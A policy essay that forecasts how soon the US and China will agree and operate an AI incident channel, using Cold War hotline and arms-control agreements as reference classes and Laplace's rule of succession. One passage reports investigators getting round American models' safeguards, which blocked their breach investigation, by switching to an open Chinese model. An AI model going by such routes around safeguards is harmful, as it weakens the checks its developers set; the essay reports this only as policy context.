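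There was also no public sign by 5 December that the incident channel was operating. Neither government appears to have announced a test message, a responsible office or an opening date. They may have made progress in private, since secrecy would be normal for a security channel. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, which would be an obvious occasion to announce the channel's opening if it is operating.

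## Are narrow agreements the right comparison for early US–China AI accords?

Narrow agreements are a good guide to how soon Washington and Beijing will announce or sign a first accord on AI. They are a weaker guide to whether the accord will work, and a poor one to when the two governments might limit AI development. The argument for using them has four premises:

1. The first AI accords will concern communication, conduct or information, and will not limit what either country builds.
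2. Washington and Moscow usually signed agreements of that kind within months of opening talks.
3. The conditions that made those agreements quick are present in the AI talks.
4. Neither the new partner nor the new technology removes those conditions.

If all four hold, a forecaster should start from the Hotline and similar agreements, and leave START for later questions.

### What the first accords are likely to cover

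Most published proposals are for the two governments to talk to each other, and few are for them to limit anything. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024), which appeared weeks after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, uses the 1963 Hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents as models. Ruhl suggested that the two countries could open a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. In his hypothetical example, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese that the drone's actions are unintended.

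Ruhl also suggested that each country give advance notice of major training runs, much as the 1971 agreement required notice of some missile launches. This is more demanding than the rest of his plan, because the notice would reveal what a company is about to build. Adding this clause could considerably slow a negotiation that began with a hotline.

Two further proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Karson and Koh propose a voluntary communication line for sharing technical facts about incidents such as malfunctions, loss of control or the theft of a model. It would exclude blame, intelligence and arguments about AI policy. The State Department could run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's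 lead AI regulator.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, go further and propose a standing forum that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents and review incidents afterwards. Elmgren is the Karson of the other proposal, so the two proposals are not independent. They model the forum on the 1998 maritime agreement, and argue that such forums last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The maritime meetings are an imperfect example, since China cancelled them in 2022 and they resumed only in 2024.

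The most modest plan comes from the Brookings Institution. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical experts from both countries compare their methods for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining for concessions. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. They argue that each president already favoured that policy for his own reasons, and that officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If the AI dialogue follows this example, forecasters could wait a long time for a signed agreement, because neither government would be trying to write one.

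Some people want limits early. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas are too ambitious for the next phase of talks.

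Narrow agreements are probably the right comparison, because limits on AI have determined opponents in Washington. President Trump rejects global rules on AI, and Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue against arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). Even people who favour arms control for AI doubt the timing. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) accept that it may be too early and point to confidence-building measures in the meantime.

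The premise about content is therefore fairly safe, partly because governments tend to begin with whatever is easiest. It also leaves open whether the first accord has already happened. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which covered the same summit, compared the incident channel to a nuclear hotline.

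### How often such agreements were quick

Of the five agreements usually cited, only the Hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with communication or conduct. The test ban, the nuclear initiatives and the Moscow Treaty dealt with weapons, so they are weak evidence about how long a warning line takes to negotiate. A better list adds the later Hotline upgrades, the 1971 agreement on accidents, the risk reduction centres, the notices of missile launches and the joint warning centre in Moscow. This gives eight agreements with a usable starting date for their talks, and the two governments signed five of them within a year of that date.

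Five of the eight agreements were concluded quickly, which is barely enough to say that such agreements usually are. Two of the three slow ones, the 1971 agreements on accidents and on upgrading the hotline to satellite, were negotiated in the same working group within the strategic arms talks. They might have been concluded sooner if negotiated on their own.

A more serious objection is that counting from the opening of talks leaves out the wait beforehand. Moscow took two and a half years to accept talks on incidents at sea, and more than five to accept a separate agreement on launch notices. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi also rested on five years of unofficial discussions between American and Chinese experts, convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University. A forecaster who counted from May 2024, when an American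 official publicly urged such a pledge, would have thought it took six months.

American and Chinese officials were discussing the incident channel by 20 September 2026, so the relevant figure for it is the time from talks to signature. That figure would be far too optimistic for subjects that neither government has formally raised, such as notice of training runs, because it leaves out the time before talks begin.

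### Whether the same conditions are present

The AI talks clearly share several of the conditions behind the quick agreements. A government gives up little by warning another about an accident. A warning line needs no inspectors and no Senate vote, and both presidents have endorsed the idea. The negotiators have also kept the most divisive subject, American controls on chip exports, out of the talks. Even McGuire, who wants those controls tightened, thinks the safety talks should leave them out.

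Karson and Koh see another favourable sign in the two governments beginning to fear similar things. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of its skill at finding software flaws, and the Trump administration then took more interest in overseeing advanced models. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. These shared fears could speed up an agreement. China has asked for concessions in return for joining earlier channels, but it would have less leverage to do so if it wanted the channel for its own protection.

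The main objection is that an AI incident is harder to define than a collision. In 1967 nobody on the USS *Walker* doubted that a Soviet destroyer had hit their ship. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026) discusses a much less obvious case, which CNN had reported earlier. In the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

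It is unclear whether a channel should have carried news of this. No model escaped or attacked anything, and a human analyst was in charge throughout. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The false report fits the first half of that definition better than the second. It was also a military matter, and they want civilian agencies to run the channel. Yet it could have started a fight between two nuclear powers, and few American officials would have wanted to call Beijing to explain it.

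The Hotline's negotiators faced the same problem with "emergency" and left the word undefined. A voluntary AI line could also leave its key term undefined, since a government would use the line whenever it thought a warning worthwhile, but a duty to report incidents would need a definition so that each side could tell when the other had broken it. Defining terms should therefore slow the accord only if the governments want obligations, as the Chinese commentary on the September talks suggested they should. However, undefined terms can lead to disputes later. Bush and Gorbachev left "central storage" undefined in 1991, and their successors argued about what it meant.

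The lack of pressure to settle soon may be a greater obstacle to a quick agreement. In Fearon's bargaining model, two governments hold out longest when going without an agreement does them little harm. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to the 1963 hotline soon after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them the danger of slow messages. No AI incident has yet frightened Trump and Xi in the same way, and either can put off the details of a warning line for a year with little consequence.

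### Companies own the models, and the models keep changing

Fujimoto and Benz cite three differences between nuclear weapons and AI from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that need large facilities, while AI is digital. AI also advances fast enough to change while diplomats are still negotiating.

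A company may know about an incident long before any government does. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes how Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, investigated a breach of its systems. Its staff first tried American models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. They then used GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model. Because the investigation involved both an American company and a Chinese model, diplomats from either country might have struggled to say whose incident it was.

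However, a government can pass on a warning about a model it does not own. Karson and Koh note that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements to test models from the major American developers before release, and that the Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments in China. Each government therefore has some way of getting information from its companies. Private ownership makes it harder to send a useful warning in time, but it hardly delays governments in signing an agreement to share what they know.

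The pace of change in AI matters only for some kinds of agreement. The Hotline memorandum remained useful after the teletype became obsolete because it was about a connection between two governments, which could change the equipment by later agreement. A channel for "serious AI incidents" could similarly survive new models. A rule that depends on a technical threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training, would become outdated much faster. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. This would also leave less to renegotiate every few months.

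### Beijing's unanswered calls

China's habit of ignoring crisis channels is the strongest objection to using Soviet cases. Ruhl admits the problem but thinks it makes practice with hotlines more important. That is a good reason to build a channel, but it isn't evidence that officials will answer it.

American and Chinese proposals for new channels also moved more slowly than the Soviet cases would suggest. The two sides took several years to agree on the defence telephone link, and by early December 2026 they had still not announced the signing of their memorandum on military crisis communications.

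Unrelated disputes could interrupt the AI talks too. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the day after the Shenzhen meeting, lists new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the improvement in relations. China could still suspend the talks in protest at chip controls even if the controls were kept off the agenda.

Karson and Koh hope that civilian hosts will help, because military channels are especially exposed to political shocks. The record gives this limited support. In 1999 President Jiang refused to talk to President Clinton for several days, although they had their own line, which neither military ran. Routine use, which Karson and Koh also recommend, seems more promising, because an official who exchanges technical notes every month has less need to ask permission before confirming receipt of an urgent one.

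The argument is therefore weaker when the partner is China rather than the Soviet Union or Russia. It is somewhat weaker for signing a text, because US–China agreements have been slower, and much weaker for using a channel.

### The case for starting from the large treaties

Someone who worries about dangerous models could accept all of this and still find the conclusion irrelevant. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong. To stop a company from building a dangerous model, the two governments would need limits and a way to verify them. On this view, the accords worth forecasting resemble START, and a forecaster who counts hotlines is answering an easier but less important question.

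Oliver Guest made the most detailed forecast of this kind in 2023, when he was a researcher at Rethink Priorities. He considered an agreement that would forbid risky training runs and check compliance through monitoring built into chips, on-site inspections and dedicated institutions. He estimated that reaching a signed agreement would take about four years, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight years.

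Guest assumed that at the start of the four years, policy elites and the public in both countries were already so worried about extreme risks that drastic measures were politically possible. He also assumed that advocates pushed hard for the agreement. Even then, he thought there was only about a 40 per cent chance that Washington and Beijing would negotiate seriously enough to finish, given time. He got this by multiplying a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow.

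His timing came from five reference classes.

| Past agreements | Average time to negotiate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic arms agreements | 3.4 years | 10% |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapon | 3.9 years | 20% |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements for richer countries | 9.4 years | 20% |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 years | 20% |
| Multilateral security agreements that a great power proposed | 3.2 years | 30% |

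The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered it to four, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. Without the safeguards agreements, the same weights give an average of 3.3 years.

These averages measure how long completed agreements took and exclude talks that failed. The same selection effect makes the quick agreements look more encouraging than they should. Guest knew this and looked for a good reference class showing how often proposed agreements come about. He found none, so he relied on his own judgement for the 40 per cent estimate.

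Fujimoto and Benz give a reason to think even the large treaties are too hopeful a comparison. Treaty inspectors measure physical things. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model will behave safely. The objection is strong against a treaty about what models may do, but weaker against Guest's kind of agreement, because inspectors could count chips and data centres.

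The two positions are compatible because one is about the first accords and the other is about the most consequential ones. A forecaster errs only by using one reference class for both, for instance by expecting limits to follow as quickly as September's agreement on a channel.

### A worked forecast

The past cases can be turned into rough probabilities with the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century:

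probability of success next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2).

The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. A forecaster who has seen three successes in three cases would therefore put the chance of success in the next case at 80 per cent, instead of concluding that failure is impossible.

The next table lists the US–Soviet and US–Russian cases on communication, conduct and information. Where no separate proposal has a clear date, the first column starts from the opening of the wider talks or from the leaders' first agreement to pursue the idea. The table omits two 1989 agreements, on bomber exercises and dangerous military activities, because their starting dates are unclear.

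| Case | Signed within a year of the first separate proposal | Signed within a year of talks opening | Working within a year of signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accidents agreement (1971) | No | No | No new system |
| Hotline satellites (1971) | No | No | No |
| Incidents at Sea (1972) | No | Yes | No new system |
| Hotline facsimile (1984) | No | Yes | No |
| Risk reduction centres (1987) | No | Yes | Yes |
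| Missile launch notices (1988) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joint warning centre (June 2000) | No | No | No |
| Wider launch notices (December 2000) | Start unclear | Start unclear | No |
| Bush's worry about misread missile tests (2008) | No | No talks | No agreement |

The results for all four questions are below. The late and early starting points differ from question to question, as explained after the table.

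| Question | Late start | Early start | Late start, with US–China cases | Early start, with US–China cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A channel announced, within one year | 50% (3 of 6) | 25% (1 of 6) | 50% (4 of 8) | 20% (1 of 8) |
| A text signed, within one year | 60% (5 of 8) | 18% (1 of 9) | 44% (6 of 14) | 18% (2 of 15) |
| A channel working, within one year | 44% (3 of 7) | 33% (2 of 7) | 55% (5 of 9) | 27% (2 of 9) |
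| A verified limit, within four years | 44% (3 of 7) | 22% (1 of 7) | No case to add | No case to add |

Whether a channel would be announced has already been settled, so this question serves as a test of the method. The reference class is official proposals for a link, a notice or a rule of conduct. A proposal counts as a success if the other side accepted the idea, or talks on it, within a year. Three proposals succeeded (the Hotline, the facsimile machines and the launch notices of 1988) and three failed (the naval rules of 1968, Reagan's first offer of launch notices in 1982 and Bush's conversation of 2008), a success rate of 50 per cent. Adding two US–China cases, the defence link (a failure) and the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons (a success), does not change the rate.

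On 20 September 2026, a forecaster using this class would have given the incident channel an even chance of being agreed within a year, and the two governments accepted it in five days. One success does not prove the method sound, but a forecaster who expected it to take years would have done much worse. The early start is the first serious suggestion by anyone, including people outside government. Measured from then, the Hotline does not count as quick, because Schelling had suggested it in 1958, and neither do the risk reduction centres. The AI channel would not count either, since Ruhl proposed one 27 months before the governments agreed to it.

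If the forecast is about whether a text will be signed, the reference class is the agreements in the first table, and a success is a signature within a year. The year can be counted from the opening of talks (the late start) or from the first separate proposal (the early start). This choice matters more than any other in the exercise, because the late start gives an answer of 60 per cent and the early start gives 18 per cent.

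Of the six relevant US–China cases, only the 1998 maritime agreement was concluded quickly. The leaders' hotline, the defence link, the 2014 memoranda, the memorandum on military crises and the Geneva AI talks either took longer or produced nothing. Adding the six cases lowers the late-start figure to 44 per cent, partly because of how they are dated. For most of them, the date of the proposal is known but the date of the first meeting is not. If talks on the leaders' hotline began less than a year before April 1998, for example, the figure would be 50 per cent.

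A forecaster in early December 2026 also has to allow for the 76 days that have passed since 20 September without a signature. The Hotline and the 1988 launch notices took less time than that, so they drop out of the comparison. The remaining four successes in 12 cases give an estimate of 36 per cent for a signed text by 20 September 2027. This may be slightly high, because the governments in the older cases mostly wanted a text to sign and MacCarthy and Schonander's kind of dialogue would not need one, so about one in three seems reasonable.

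For **a channel in working use**, the comparison class is links, centres and notification systems. A system counts as a success if it was running within a year of the start date. The late start date is when the agreement was signed. The early one is when the governments agreed in principle or, if that has no date, when they first held talks or made proposals.

US–China cases raise the late-start figure. Washington and Beijing had both the leaders' hotline and the defence link running within a year of agreeing on each, although China was slow to accept the defence link and slow to answer both lines.

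The September announcement is closer to an agreement in principle than to the Hotline memorandum, which had an annex on wires and spare parts, so the early start suits it better. That start gives a 27 to 33 per cent chance of a working channel by late September 2027. Nothing since the announcement suggests a higher figure. On 10 November, Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries planned to set up, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

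A channel would count as working if it carried a test message. Getting an answer in a crisis is harder. American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, 2001, 2020, 2022 and 2023 and got a prompt answer once, which gives an estimate of two in seven, or 29 per cent. Multiplying this by the chance of a working channel within a year gives about an 8 to 10 per cent chance of both a working channel and an answer to the first urgent call. That is probably too low for a warning about an accident, because most of the unanswered calls followed an American action that had angered Beijing, and a warning might contain information that Chinese officials wanted.

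The narrow agreements are no help in forecasting a verified limit on AI development. The reference class for such a limit is talks on arms limits with inspections, and talks count as a success if they produced an agreement that was signed within four years and later entered into force. The successes are the second round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the talks on measuring underground tests that began in 1987, and New START. The failures are the test-ban talks that opened in 1958, the first round on intermediate-range missiles, START, which took almost a decade, and START II, which never entered into force.

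The resulting 44 per cent is the same as the late-start figure for a working channel, but that does not make the two equally likely. A verified limit is allowed four years instead of one, and its figure applies only once talks have opened. The United States and China have not opened talks on a verified limit. The early-start count runs from the first proposal or the first round of talks, with the two rounds on intermediate-range missiles combined into one case and Eisenhower's Open Skies plan added. The success rate then falls to 22 per cent. Only New START meets the four-year deadline, and it does so narrowly because the two sides began discussing a successor to START in 2006.

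There is no US–China case to add, and with no cases at all the rule gives 50 per cent, which is absurd for this question. An alternative is to count presidential terms instead of talks. Twelve American presidential terms ended between the opening of diplomatic relations in 1979 and the start of 2025, and none produced a verified US–China limit on any weapon. With no successes in 12 terms, the rule gives a 7 per cent chance of one in the next four years. That could be too low, because in most of those terms nobody was seriously trying, or too high, because inspectors have never had to check an AI model.

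A different calculation, using Guest's figures, gives a similar answer. If serious talks have a 40 per cent chance, and half of those talks finish within four years, the chance of a signed agreement is 20 per cent. That estimate applies only if there is widespread alarm in both countries and advocates push hard. A forecaster who gives even odds to those conditions, and almost no chance of an agreement without them, would put the overall chance at 10 per cent.

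These percentages rest on very few cases. In five of the eight cases, a text was signed within a year of talks opening. Under the rule's assumptions, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 83 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. The rule also treats the cases as independent, although the two 1971 agreements came from one working group. Counting them as a single case would raise the estimate from 60 to 67 per cent.
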